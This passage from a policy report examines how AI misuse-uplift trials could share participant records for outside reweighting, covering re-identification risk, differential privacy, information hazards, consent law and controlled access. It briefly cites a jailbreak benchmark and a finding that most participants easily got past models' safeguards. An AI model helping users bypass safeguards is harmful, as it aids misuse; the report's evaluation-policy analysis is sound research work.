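Reweighting becomes possible at the second level. A study can meet the first level by reporting that it shared no data, which helps an outsider no more than a refusal under CONSORT. The third level would also protect against inconsistencies like those found in the Amazon, Scale AI and Los Alamos papers. The guidelines cite research showing that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

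The fourth level does not quite describe reweighting. Analysts who try another method on the same data are usually checking whether the original answer holds up, but reweighting for a different set of attackers answers a new question, so a different result would not mean that the first was wrong. Both kinds of analysis need the same records. The guidelines also report a large project in which researchers reanalysed social and behavioural studies. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original numbers. A developer whose policy depends on a numerical threshold would have reason to care about the 34% figure.

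Several of the guidelines cover the data needed to calculate the weights. Under these guidelines, researchers should measure covariates before assignment and compare the sample with the target population, both overall and within each arm. They should give every participant an identifier that links baseline answers to results, and publish a flow diagram that accounts for participants who dropped out. They should also deposit de-identified participant data in a public repository with a full codebook. A study that did all this would provide every input on the list for the calculation.

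If Amazon had followed these guidelines, an outsider could have used each participant's coursework, experience with language models, study arm and expert scores to calculate the uplift for attackers who use AI every day. The outsider wouldn't have needed the attack plans, since the scores are the outcome. They could also have checked whether the study had 527 participants or 531.

Misuse studies may not adopt the guidelines as written. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following them improves research, and that smaller teams may struggle with the cost. It also applies the same rules to every subject, from education to weapons, and its data-sharing guideline names only public repositories. CONSORT is more flexible about access because authors can describe an application process. A workable rule for misuse studies could take the list of what to record and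 share from the guidelines but allow controlled access, as CONSORT does.

The guidelines also ask researchers to let participants consent separately to different uses of their data. Researchers have to do this at the start. If they promised participants that only the study team would see their answers, they may have to contact everyone again before sharing the records, and some people will be unreachable or will refuse. Those who can't be reached may differ from the rest, so the remaining data could need a further correction.

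## Could participants be identified from the shared data?

People who know the participants could probably recognise some of them in the records of a small local trial, even with the names removed. Strangers would find it much harder, and have seldom managed it in tests on carefully prepared medical data. The main risk therefore comes from classmates, colleagues and other participants, who already know who took part and need only a few more facts to pick out a record.

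### Who could recognise a participant

Privacy specialists distinguish direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, from indirect identifiers, such as age, sex and education, which identify someone only in combination. Reweighting does not need direct identifiers, so the data holder can delete them, but many of the covariates it uses are indirect identifiers.

Active Site recruited in greater Boston, and about four in five participants were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues report that people attended either a morning or an afternoon session and that the two arms worked in separate spaces, which makes four groups averaging about 38 people. Each group met five days a week for eight weeks. Members knew which arm their group was in, could see one another's sex and approximate age, and had probably heard what many of the others studied. If the records showed only one person over 50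 with a master's degree in that arm, the rest of the group would know whose results those were.

The study gave each participant a pseudonym for daily use, such as "Wise Wolf", and a secret code for submitting samples. These helped keep scorers from learning which arm each participant was in, but they didn't hide participants' identities from the people working beside them in the lab.

The published tables already reveal some information about individuals. Some ethnic categories contain one person in an arm, and one of these people appears in the table for all participants but not in the table for those who met the attendance requirement. Anyone who knew that person from the trial could conclude that they had left or missed too many sessions. Attendance isn't very sensitive, but comparing tables this way could also reveal whether someone succeeded, even in a larger group. If one table showed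 5 successes among 12 people and the other showed 4 among 11, the missing person must have succeeded.

An intruder can identify someone more easily if they already know that the person took part. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, measured the risk with and without that knowledge. If the intruder knows, the risk depends on how many participants share the person's traits. Otherwise, it depends on how many people in the wider population do. A record that fits only one participant might fit hundreds of Boston students, so a data holder that compares its records with the whole city will report a much lower risk than one that compares participants only with each other. For a trial that recruited classmates, it is right to compare participants only with each other, because classmates may know who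 took part.

Covariates also differ in how easily other people can find them out. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy*, which the EU's medicines regulator first published in 2016, treats a variable as an identifier only if it stays stable, differs between people and is something an intruder could know. Age, sex and degree meet all three conditions, but an intruder is unlikely to know that a participant scored 7 out of 30 for biology experience or 112 for reasoning. Task experience and AI proficiency are harder for a classmate to look up than demographics, and they are also more useful for reweighting.

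Dates need more care here than in medicine. Drug companies often replace calendar dates with the number of days since a patient joined, which hides the date because patients join at different times. Active Site's participants all started together, so "day 31" reveals the calendar date, and somebody may remember who succeeded that day. Sharing only the week of each success would make participants harder to identify while still letting an analyst estimate the uplift under a shorter deadline.

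Chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, which are not needed for reweighting, are riskier to share than any covariate. Participants may mention their names, courses or employers in them, and most of the AI arm also uploaded images.

### What exposure could cost a participant

Patients worry that a leak of their medical data could lead to discrimination at work, worse access to insurance or trouble getting a loan, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020). Uplift studies collect little medical information, but their results could harm participants in other ways. A news story might name a student as one of the few people who made a virus with the help of AI. The virus in the Active Site trial was harmless, but an employer or an official deciding on a visa or security clearance might not learn that. In Amazon's study,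 participants played the part of attackers, so a high score for a plan to hurt people would be embarrassing. Failing a task or getting a low reasoning score can also be embarrassing.

A wrong match could do the same damage to someone who was never in the trial. Branson and colleagues point out that the only way to rule out false matches is to share nothing, because anyone can attach random names to records.

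### How many combinations 153 people allow

The regulator's guidance takes the probability of re-identification to be 1 divided by the number of participants who share the same indirect identifiers, so it is 1 for someone with a unique combination and 0.2 for someone in a group of five. Statisticians commonly hide any count below five in published tables. If at least five people must share each combination, 153 participants can have at most 30 combinations, and only if they are spread almost evenly across them.

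| Covariates shared | Combinations | Combinations when arm is included | Average number of people in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes/no | 4 | 8 | 19.1 |
| Three yes/no | 8 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Four yes/no | 16 | 32 | 4.8 |
| Five with three levels each | 243 | 486 | 0.3 |

The count should include the study arm because fellow participants know who was in which arm. At most three yes/no covariates therefore fit within the limit of 30. Even three may be too many, because real samples are uneven. For example, the control arm had only 7 people with a bachelor's or master's degree. Any further yes/no trait would either put all 7 in the same group or leave a group of three or fewer.

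Medicines regulators use a stricter figure for trial reports that drug companies have to publish. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) state that EMA and Health Canada encourage a maximum risk of 0.09. At that risk, each combination of characteristics would have to be shared by about 11 people, so a trial of 153 could have at most 13 combinations. Two yes/no covariates and the arm would fit, but a third covariate would not. For public release, EMA advises companies to apply the threshold to the person at highest risk rather than to the average risk. It considers a higher risk acceptable when only approved users can see the data.

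The threshold is advisory, and companies have often judged the risk without calculating it. Branson and colleagues report that 61% of the submissions published under the European policy by 2018 relied on a judgement such as "low risk", while 10% used a calculation. The agency now asks companies that rely on such judgements to justify them.

A minimum group size also doesn't hide what the members of a group have in common. If all five people in a group failed, anyone who knows that a friend belongs to it learns that the friend failed. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so everyone in most groups would have failed. A group in which everyone succeeded would be more worrying, since it would expose five people at once. A stricter rule could require each group to include more than one outcome, but the data holder might then have to merge the groups whose success rates an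 analyst wants to compare.

Applying the rule of five to successes as well as people would be too strict for rare outcomes. It would have stopped Hong and colleagues from publishing that 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core tasks.

### How often re-identification succeeds

Many trial datasets that researchers already share look risky when judged by group size. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues obtained 70 of them, with a median of 355 participants. In 56, at least one person had a unique combination of indirect identifiers. Another 7 still contained direct identifiers, such as dates of birth or initials, although their owners had labelled them anonymised. On average across the 70, about 79% of participants were in groups of roughly five or fewer. But these scores measure how detailed the data are. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't necessarily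 mean a real threat, because the threat also depends on an intruder's motives and resources.

Attempts at re-identification give more direct evidence, but their success rates vary widely. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) found 14 studies of successful attacks. One attack on health data identified 1 person out of 135,000, while another identified 79% of 550 people. The second attack used data that had not been properly de-identified, so it is weak evidence of the risk for carefully prepared records.

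Branson and colleagues tested whether patients could be identified from a carefully anonymised trial report. A specialist firm anonymised the report of an eye-drop trial to the 0.09 standard, and a separate company then tried to name the 500 American patients in it. Using social media, death records and other public sources, the company found six suspected matches, all with low confidence. Each took about 24 hours of work. Nobody checked whether the matches were correct, but about 23% of suspected matches were in earlier studies, which would mean one or two people here. The drug's maker and the anonymising firm both had staff among the researchers and an interest in a reassuring result, although the company that made the attempt was independent. AI agents can now do much of this searching, so 24 hours per match is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020.

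The test is also a poor guide to how well a classmate could identify a participant, because the patients came from dozens of clinics and the searchers knew none of them. Branson and colleagues also describe an exercise in which volunteers tried to find people in detailed tables from the 2011 UK census. All but one of the claimed identifications involved people the volunteers knew. These claims were correct 36% of the time for neighbours and 61% of the time for the volunteers themselves or their relatives.

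Location also makes matching easier. In a test on a British spending survey, 43% of suspected matches were correct when the data included a detailed classification of the area where each person lived, compared with 10% when it was left out. Deleting the location column from a single-site uplift trial's data doesn't conceal the location, because the paper names the city.

### What each protection does to the reweighted result

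The simplest protection is to drop a field. This usually makes little difference to the analysis if the field is sex or ethnicity, but it can ruin the estimate if the field is an effect modifier. In the worked example, an outsider who couldn't see participants' laboratory experience would have only the average uplift of 9 points and could not calculate the attackers' uplift of 19 points.

Coarser categories do less harm, as long as the people within each category gain about equally from AI or the mix of people within it is the same among attackers as in the study. Suppose the 20 experienced people in each arm of that example consisted of 15 with a little experience, whose uplift was 20 points, and 5 with a lot, whose uplift was 40. Merged into one category, their uplift is 25 points. If three-quarters of the experienced attackers had a lot of experience, the category's uplift should be 35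 points, and the reweighted uplift should be 26 points instead of 19. An analyst who received only the merged category couldn't detect the error.

Merging categories also gives participants only limited protection. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues tried it on a trial with 240 participants, each of whom had a unique combination of four traits. Putting age, height and weight into bands of 10 units left 123 combinations, and bands of 20 units left 52. Merging the smallest bands and then removing either age or weight left 15 to 17, but at least one participant still had a unique combination. A large sample isn't enough to prevent this, since one trial with 19,435 participants had 2,570 combinations, while another with 537 had only 8.

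The data holder can instead suppress small cells by leaving them blank. It usually has to blank some larger cells too, so that readers can't recover the missing numbers by subtracting from the totals. Suppression removes people with unusual combinations of traits, and the analyst may need those people to represent attackers. If the results are blank for a group that makes up 10% of the modelled attackers, that group's uplift could be anything from −100 to 100 points, so the reweighted figure could move by 10 points in either direction. Leaving the group out gives a single number but assumes that its members gain as much from AI as everyone else.

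Swapping values between participants is worse for reweighting. If the data holder shuffled everyone's education, the one-way table would stay correct, but the data would lose the link between education and success that reweighting depends on.

**Synthetic data** are records of invented people, generated from a statistical model of the real ones. They preserve only the patterns that the model includes. If the model assumes that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount, the invented participants will behave that way even if the real ones did not, and an outsider who reweights them will mostly recover the data holder's assumption. Generating 10,000 records adds no information to the original 153, although standard software would report a much smaller standard error. Synthetic data can also fail to protect privacy, because a flexible model can reproduce an unusual participant's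 record almost exactly. They are most useful for testing code. Active Site could release synthetic records in the same format as the real data so that outsiders could run its published analysis and prepare their own.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one person can affect what the data holder publishes. The data holder adds random noise to each count so that adding or removing one participant changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) protect people better. In the most common method, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.4.

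In the Active Site trial, 4 people completed the core tasks with AI and 5 without. With that much noise on each count, the AI arm would appear ahead in a little over a quarter of releases. However, the trial was already so imprecise that the noise would raise the standard error of the uplift only from about 3.8 points to 4.6.

Reweighting magnifies the noise. In the worked example, noise on the four success counts would raise the standard error of the 19-point estimate from 10.1 to about 12.3 points, even if the data holder published the group sizes exactly. That increase may be tolerable for one yes/no covariate, but in a group with five people in each arm, the noise alone would give the estimated uplift a standard deviation of 40 points.

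Each extra table also weakens the protection unless more noise is added. To publish results for all five Active Site tasks at a total ε of 1, the data holder could give each task an ε of 0.2, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise in each count to about 7. For cell culture, the noise in the uplift would then be about 13 points, nearly as large as the uplift.

Differential privacy has two advantages over blank cells. An intruder who knows the results of four people in a group of five can work out the fifth from an exact count, but not with confidence from a noisy one. The data holder can also publish the amount of noise, so that analysts can include it in their standard errors. Differential privacy suits a few important tables better than a full cross-tabulation.

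### What consent and the law allow

In the United States, many consent forms must address data sharing. The Common Rule, which governs most research on people that federal agencies fund or conduct, applies this requirement when a study collects identifiable information. The form must say either that researchers may remove identifiers and then use or share the data for other research without asking again, or that they will not do so. If the form allows sharing, researchers can generally share records from which the recipient could not readily identify anyone, and reanalysing those records usually requires no new consent. The same records might well meet that test for an analyst in another city but not for a participant's classmate.

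Privately funded studies may fall outside the Common Rule, but their ethics boards often apply similar standards. Active Site obtained approval from such a board, but its paper does not report what the consent form said about sharing data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is harder to satisfy. It covers organisations based in the EU and some others that collect data about people there, and the UK has a very similar law. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, but data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Replacing names with codes is not enough by itself. In a small trial where classmates could recognise each other, a public file with one row per person would probably still be personal data.

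The GDPR allows researchers to share personal data if they have a legal basis, such as consent or a task in the public interest, and tell participants who will receive the data. It relaxes some rules for scientific research if researchers protect people's data, for example by collecting no more than they need. Data on ethnicity has extra protection, which is another reason to leave it out.

The legal boundary between coded and anonymous data is unsettled. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. EMA (2025), responding to draft guidelines on the subject, asked Europe's data protection authorities to explain more clearly what makes data anonymous. A data holder can't safely assume that removing names will take its records outside data protection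 law.

Researchers should therefore ask for permission to share data when they recruit people, because participants can decide how much to reveal only if they know who will see their answers. Researchers should explain on the consent form that acquaintances might recognise a participant's record, and that nobody can withdraw a file once it is public. They can ask separately about publishing the data and about letting approved analysts use it, so that someone who refuses publication can still agree to use by analysts. Branson and colleagues cite research in which trial participants supported sharing if there were adequate safeguards.

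Waiting until after the trial to ask participants for permission to share their data can change the result, because the people who left early are likely to be the hardest to reach. If Active Site had waited and obtained permission only from the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, an outsider would have calculated an uplift in cell culture of 17.2 points instead of 13.6.

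## Could the shared data help an attacker?

The data an outsider needs for reweighting contain almost nothing that would teach someone to carry out an attack. An attacker could still learn from them which people do best with an AI model and where people get stuck, but it is harder to judge how useful that would be.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many kinds it lists matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because a capable person may only need to learn that something can be done. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to the most potent of many options, even if all of them are already public. Participant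 records contain few dangerous details, so the concern is mainly idea and attention hazards.

### What each field could reveal

| Field | Does reweighting need it? | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates | Yes | On their own, only who volunteered |
| Study arm | Yes | With outcomes, how much AI helped |
| Overall success | Yes | With covariates, which kinds of people did best |
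| Step reached | Only for partial progress | Where people get stuck, with and without AI |
| Task materials and scoring rules | No | What the work involves and what counts as doing it well |
| Chat transcripts | No | The models' advice, and the prompts that produced it |
| Search logs | No | Which public sources people relied on |

Knowing which step each person reached is useful mainly when few people finish, as in the Active Site trial. Outsiders also need to know what counted as success, but a general description is enough.

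Most of the hazardous content is in the files that reweighting doesn't need. In a planning study such as Amazon's, the participants' answers are attack plans. Transcripts may contain a model's advice on a dangerous step, along with the prompt wording that elicited it. Search logs are less hazardous, but they could save an attacker time by showing which sources successful participants used.

The risk of sharing a data field depends as much on the study's tasks as on the field itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish the results, risk accidentally breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This also makes the records safer to share. Active Site used harmless materials and designed its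 tasks so that none used the product of another, so even its transcripts are probably less dangerous than Amazon's.

### What an attacker might do with the records

A group choosing whom to recruit would care more about people's success rates with AI than about their uplift. In the worked example, 45% of experienced people and 10% of inexperienced people succeed with AI, so the group would choose someone with experience. It would probably have done so without the study.

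A surprising result would be more useful to an attacker than an expected one. If a trial found that physics graduates with AI did as well as trained biologists, a group with a physicist but no biologist might attempt an attack it had ruled out. The records would then create an idea hazard even if they contained no instructions.

Data on how participants did at each step could help a group plan an attack. If most people with AI fail at the same step, the group knows where to spend its money or bring in a specialist. It could also use results for each AI model to choose which product to use.

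MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, withheld results of that last kind. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. MLCommons published an overall grade for each system, but pooled the systems when it reported results by type of hazard and type of attack. It treated each disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. It also considered whether attackers are held back by a lack of information or a lack of materials.

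An attacker could also combine releases from several studies. One study might report results by skill, another by step and a third by model, and together they could give a fuller picture than any of the three teams meant to publish. Pooling also reduces noise. For the more experienced participants in Active Site's cell culture task, the interval around the uplift runs from about −18 to 27 points, which is too wide to guide anyone's choice of recruits. Five trials of that size with similar results would narrow it from 45 points to about 20. A data holder therefore has to consider what other groups have released and may release later.

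### Why the added risk may be small

Much of this information is already public. Hong and colleagues published the share of participants in each arm who completed each laboratory step, and where the models' advice tended to be wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An attacker would learn more from those findings than from a list of participants' degrees.

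A data holder can remove most of the remaining operational content by replacing task names with codes and detailed scores with success or failure. But the codes are easy to break if each task's totals are public. If Active Site released records in which "task C" had 12 successes with AI and 14 without, anyone with the paper could see that C was molecular cloning. That would do no harm in this case, because the paper already describes the tasks. In a study with secret tasks, the data holder would have to avoid publishing the same totals under the tasks' real names.

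Secrecy also hinders defenders, because developers need to know which users gain most to design safeguards, and governments need to know whether a developer's threshold is in the right place. In the MLCommons case, child-safety experts advised that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to it. MLCommons still withheld those results from the first release, but expects to publish them in future releases, with margins of error. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

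The claim that defenders lose more from secrecy than attackers do is a judgement, because nobody has measured it. It is also a stronger argument for giving defenders the data than for publishing it, since a government institute can use records that the public never sees.

### Which fields remain in dispute

There is little reason to withhold covariates or study arm as information hazards, and little reason to publish transcripts for reweighting. It is harder to decide whether to share success broken down by skill, the step reached and the choice of model.

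Sharing success rates by skill level seems to carry little risk if the tasks are harmless and the pattern is one that people would expect. The data holder should check the uplift in each subgroup before deciding whether to share, because a low average can hide a large uplift in one group. In the worked example, uplift was 9 points overall but 25 points among experienced people.

Sharing the data only when the results are unsurprising would mislead outsiders. They would mainly receive datasets in which reweighting makes little difference, and might conclude that it seldom matters. They could also infer from a refusal that the study had found something. The data holder can avoid both problems by setting the rules for sharing before seeing the results, but may still want an exception for an extreme finding.

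Whether to share the step each participant reached is harder to decide, because knowing where each kind of person got stuck could help both outside researchers and attackers. One possible compromise is to use Active Site's scoring, which gave each task an intermediate milestone and a final criterion. The records could then show whether a person reached neither, only the milestone, or full success. For the four tasks after pipetting, outsiders would see eight thresholds instead of 22 steps. They could still study partial progress, but the records would show less precisely where each kind of person got stuck.

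Whether the shared data should include which model participants used depends on the study's design. If participants with AI could use any of several models, as in the Active Site trial, the data holder can delete this field without affecting the reweighting. If each arm had a different model, outsiders need to know which arm used which model to tell which model's uplift they have calculated. The developer has often published the average result for each model in these studies, so naming the arms gives an attacker little extra information.

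### What evaluators have decided

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the Active Site trial and authorised publication. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, had representatives on the board. Hong and colleagues name its ten members but don't give the board's reasoning or say whether it considered the participant records. The decision shows that the board thought detailed results by arm were safe to publish, but doesn't imply that it thought the records were unsafe.

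Scale AI and SecureBio classed their own main finding as an attention hazard because it shows that people with little training can now do work that used to require expertise. They published it anyway, arguing that withholding it would hide a rapidly changing risk and hold back the development of safeguards. The paper gives pooled results and leaves out operational detail. In its own account of the study, Scale AI says that the work was entirely digital and involved no biological materials, and that the researchers protected participants' privacy and kept the benchmarks confidential.

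Researchers sometimes withhold test questions only to keep a test fair, and those questions are not an information hazard. In the study, each benchmark had a code name to prevent cheating, and some participants did find questions from two public benchmarks online.

Anthropic disclosed less about the trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic published each group's average score, the time limit and the thresholds it used to judge the result. It did not publish the grading rubric, and it described the participants only as outsiders from two contractors. Paskov and colleagues cite this publication as an example of results that omit important methodological details because of safety concerns, though Anthropic doesn't say in its description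 of the trial why it left details out.

### What the guidance recommends

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with three exceptions:

- datasets that contain safety-critical information, such as questions and answers about making weapons
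- findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious actors
- test questions that could end up in the training data of later models and so spoil the test

Evaluators who withhold a dataset should describe it, explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps provide synthetic examples. They should also match the detail to the audience, which may be the public, trusted bodies such as governments, or the developer that has to fix the problem. Before sharing the results of adversarial tests, they should consider what a reader could infer from them.

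The guidance covers AI evaluations in general and doesn't discuss participant records. Covariates and success rates fit none of the three exceptions well. A breakdown by skill could fall under the second exception if it revealed something an attacker could use, but the evaluator would have to justify withholding it, because the default is to share.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) into what evaluators should publish, share only with trusted networks, or keep private. The public tier includes participants' biology expertise and experience with AI. It also includes their performance, which the Forum considers unlikely to increase risk. But the Forum puts detailed analysis of results in the trusted tier, and recommends that the detailed methods of uplift studies be shared only with trusted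 networks or kept private. It doesn't specify a tier for performance broken down by expertise.

A footnote allows evaluators to describe participants only in general terms if the results make attention hazards a concern. Outsiders would then lack the covariates they need to reweight the studies with the most worrying results. The Forum also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Such a claim may rest on low average uplift, and outsiders can use reweighting to check whether it also holds for more skilled people.

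### Is the reason safety or commercial confidentiality?

Bostrom distinguishes information that strengthens an enemy from information that strengthens a competitor, and developers have reasons to worry about both. Tasks and scoring rubrics are expensive to produce, and a rival could copy them or publicize a poor result. Outside reanalysis could also move a result past a threshold that requires costly safeguards.

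Anthropic's trial shows that a small change from reweighting might push a result past a developer's risk limit. The company considered the risk acceptable if people with the model scored at most 2.8 times as high as people without it. The averages were 63% and 25%, and Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.53. If reweighting had raised the first average to just over 70% and left the second unchanged, the ratio would have passed 2.8. Anthropic didn't rely on that margin because it judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the higher risk level. Another developer might have relied on it, and would then have had a commercial reason to keep the records private.

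Published explanations for withholding information often mix security and commercial motives. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic says the full version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses. A reader can't tell which of these accounts for a particular gap. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes some methods and datasets as too sensitive or too proprietary to publish, without specifying which reason applies to which.

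Outsiders can check whether safety would explain withholding a particular piece of data, even though they can't observe a company's motives. Safety could explain why Anthropic withheld a rubric that lists the steps of acquiring a weapon, but it hardly explains why Anthropic left out how many participants had studied biology. Outsiders can also look at who is allowed to see the data. Anthropic publishes no results from the nuclear risk tests that the US National Nuclear Security Administration runs with it, and the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics, so this secrecy is clearly not meant to protect Anthropic's trade secrets. By contrast, a company that refused to show records even to a government institute with suitable security would need a reason other than misuse, which might be commercial interests or participants' privacy.

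Another sign is selective disclosure, where a developer publishes results by skill level when they are reassuring and cites information hazards when they are not. The developer may be sincere, since alarming results can be more hazardous, but outsiders would need someone independent to confirm that.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold, because researchers could otherwise use an exception for information hazards as an excuse for selective secrecy. For each restriction, a committee that includes a reviewer with no connection to the study would complete and sign a form. The form would state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it, how widely to share the material, and when to review the decision. A public log would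 name the committee members and the categories of material withheld. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and at least half the members of the committee reconsidering it would have to be new.

Navaie accepts trade secrets as a legitimate reason to withhold some material, and compares AI developers to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how they make the drug. By that comparison, a developer could release covariates and outcomes while keeping its prompts and rubrics private. If its only objection to releasing the covariates and outcomes were commercial, it would struggle to fill in the part of the form about who could misuse them and how.

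## How could outsiders use the data without its being published?

A data holder can let outsiders reweight a study without publishing the participant records. It can send the records to approved analysts under a contract, let them work on the records inside a secure computer system, run calculations at their request, or admit evaluators to its offices.

| Arrangement | Who sees the participant records | What the outside analyst ends up with |
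|---|---|---|
| Data use agreement | The data holder and the analyst's team | A copy of the records |
| Secure research environment | The data holder and, on screen, the analyst's team | Results that a checker has approved |
| Query service | Only the data holder | The reweighted uplift and its standard error |
| Evaluators inside the company | The data holder and the evaluators | Whatever the evaluators can publish |

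### Sending the records under a contract

The analyst writes a proposal that states the target populations, the covariates needed and the method. The data holder, or a panel acting for it, reviews the proposal. The analyst's institution then signs a data use agreement. This contract limits the work to the approved purpose, forbids re-identifying participants or passing on the records, and sets a date for deleting them. Finally, the data holder removes the fields that aren't needed for the proposed analysis and sends an encrypted file.

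With that file the analyst can try several weighting methods, change the target population at will and look for mistakes in the published results.

The contract also has to specify who controls publication, because a developer with a veto could block an unwelcome result. SecureBio lets developers see its assessments before publication and identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot redact results to conceal unfavourable findings. The same rule would work here.

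*Supporting Reanalysis and Reuse of Clinical Trial Data* describes an event at which five teams tried to reproduce the results of a rectal cancer trial, using data the organisers had requested from the original investigators. The organisers also consulted the investigators about the study. Each team received the same dataset and supporting material, and all five reproduced the analyses of the main outcome, survival without a return of the disease. They lost time to incomplete protocols, broken links and supplementary materials that were hard to find. Outsiders would need the same kinds of documents to reweight an uplift study, and giving the records to several teams would show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

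The main drawback is that the data holder can't supervise how a copy is used. A contract lets the holder sue after a leak but can't undo the leak, and organisations that evaluate AI attract intruders. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

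### How clinical trial platforms handle requests

A survey cited by Le and colleagues found that researchers who write directly to a trial's investigators often get no answer. Intermediaries make requests more predictable. Vivli is a nonprofit platform with data from trials run by many drug companies and universities. The YODA Project, at Yale University, handles requests for data from trials run by a few companies, chiefly Johnson & Johnson.

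On both platforms, applicants choose trials from a public catalogue, name their research team and submit a proposal with an analysis plan. Staff check that the application is complete, and the company confirms that it can supply the data. Reviewers then judge whether the proposal has a sound scientific purpose. The applicant's institution signs a data use agreement. The analysts usually work in a secure online environment, although some of Vivli's contributors allow downloads.

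Delay is a bigger obstacle than rejection. Reviewers approve most complete proposals, but reviewing the proposal, negotiating the contract and anonymising the data can take months. Many approved projects have not led to a publication, so the number of approvals overstates how much reanalysis takes place.

A delay of several months would make uplift studies less useful, because newer models soon replace the ones they test. A data holder could avoid much of this delay by preparing an anonymised file and a standard contract before it publishes its paper.

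The two platforms differ in who approves proposals. Some of Vivli's contributors review proposals themselves, while others leave this to an independent panel. In the YODA Project, Yale decides, not the company. YODA's approach is better for a developer's uplift study, because the developer has a stake in the answer and could otherwise approve only analysts it expected to be friendly.

### Working inside a secure environment

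Statistical agencies let researchers analyse confidential census and business records on computers that the agency controls. Many of them organise the decision around the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. For an uplift study, its five parts would be:

- **Safe projects:** the analysis has a legitimate purpose, such as estimating uplift for a stated set of attackers.
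- **Safe people:** the analysts have had training in confidentiality and have signed an agreement.
- **Safe settings:** they log in to a system from which they can't download or copy files.
- **Safe data:** the data holder has removed names and any covariates the project doesn't need.
- **Safe outputs:** a trained checker inspects every result before it leaves the system.

The parts work together, so a data holder can leave more detail in the records if it controls the setting and the outputs tightly.

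The analyst logs in, sees the rows on screen, writes and runs code, and asks to export a few results. The checker looks for any figure based on very few people. A reweighted uplift for the whole target population will usually pass, but a table of the weights may not, even though it contains no outcomes. Each weight is p*(x)/p(x), and the analyst has already stated p*(x), so a reader could work out p(x), the share of trial participants with a given covariate pattern. If a pattern makes up 10% of the target and its weight is 20, it makes up 0.5% of the trial, which is one person in a trial of 200.

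Reanalyses done in secure environments can overturn a study's original conclusion. In 2015 the *BMJ* published a reanalysis of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The original paper had reported that the drug was effective, but the reanalysis found that it was no better than a placebo and caused more harm. The researchers who did the reanalysis had to view patients' case report forms through a remote desktop.

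A secure environment protects data from a small trial less well than data from a census. An analyst could photograph 153 rows with ten columns, which fit on a few screens, but nobody could copy millions of rows by hand. Protecting a small trial's data therefore depends heavily on choosing trustworthy people. The environment still prevents leaks from accidents such as a lost laptop, and an intruder who breaks into the analyst's own systems will find no file to steal.

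### Asking the data holder to run the calculation

In a query service, the analyst submits p*(x), the share of attackers with each covariate pattern, and the data holder's software returns the reweighted uplift and its standard error. In the worked example, the analyst would enter 30% for attackers without laboratory experience and 70% for those with it, and the software would return an uplift of 19 points with a standard error of 10.1.

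This arrangement suits misuse research unusually well. A medical analyst might have to upload confidential records of patients in the target population, but a misuse analyst would upload only a list of percentages describing the modelled attackers. The study participants' records also stay with the study team, which may matter if participants consented only to that. The service could return results in seconds, without a contract for each analyst.

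### How two queries can expose one person

The weakness is that an analyst can compare answers. Suppose one person in the AI arm and four in the control arm had both a computing degree and experience of growing cells. The analyst first submits a target population that leaves this pattern out, and the service returns 19.00 points. The second target consists of 98% the first population and 2% people with the rare pattern, and the service returns 20.12. The reweighted uplift is the average of the patterns' uplifts, weighted by their shares, so if u is the uplift for the rare pattern,

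20.12 = 0.98 × 19.00 + 0.02 × u

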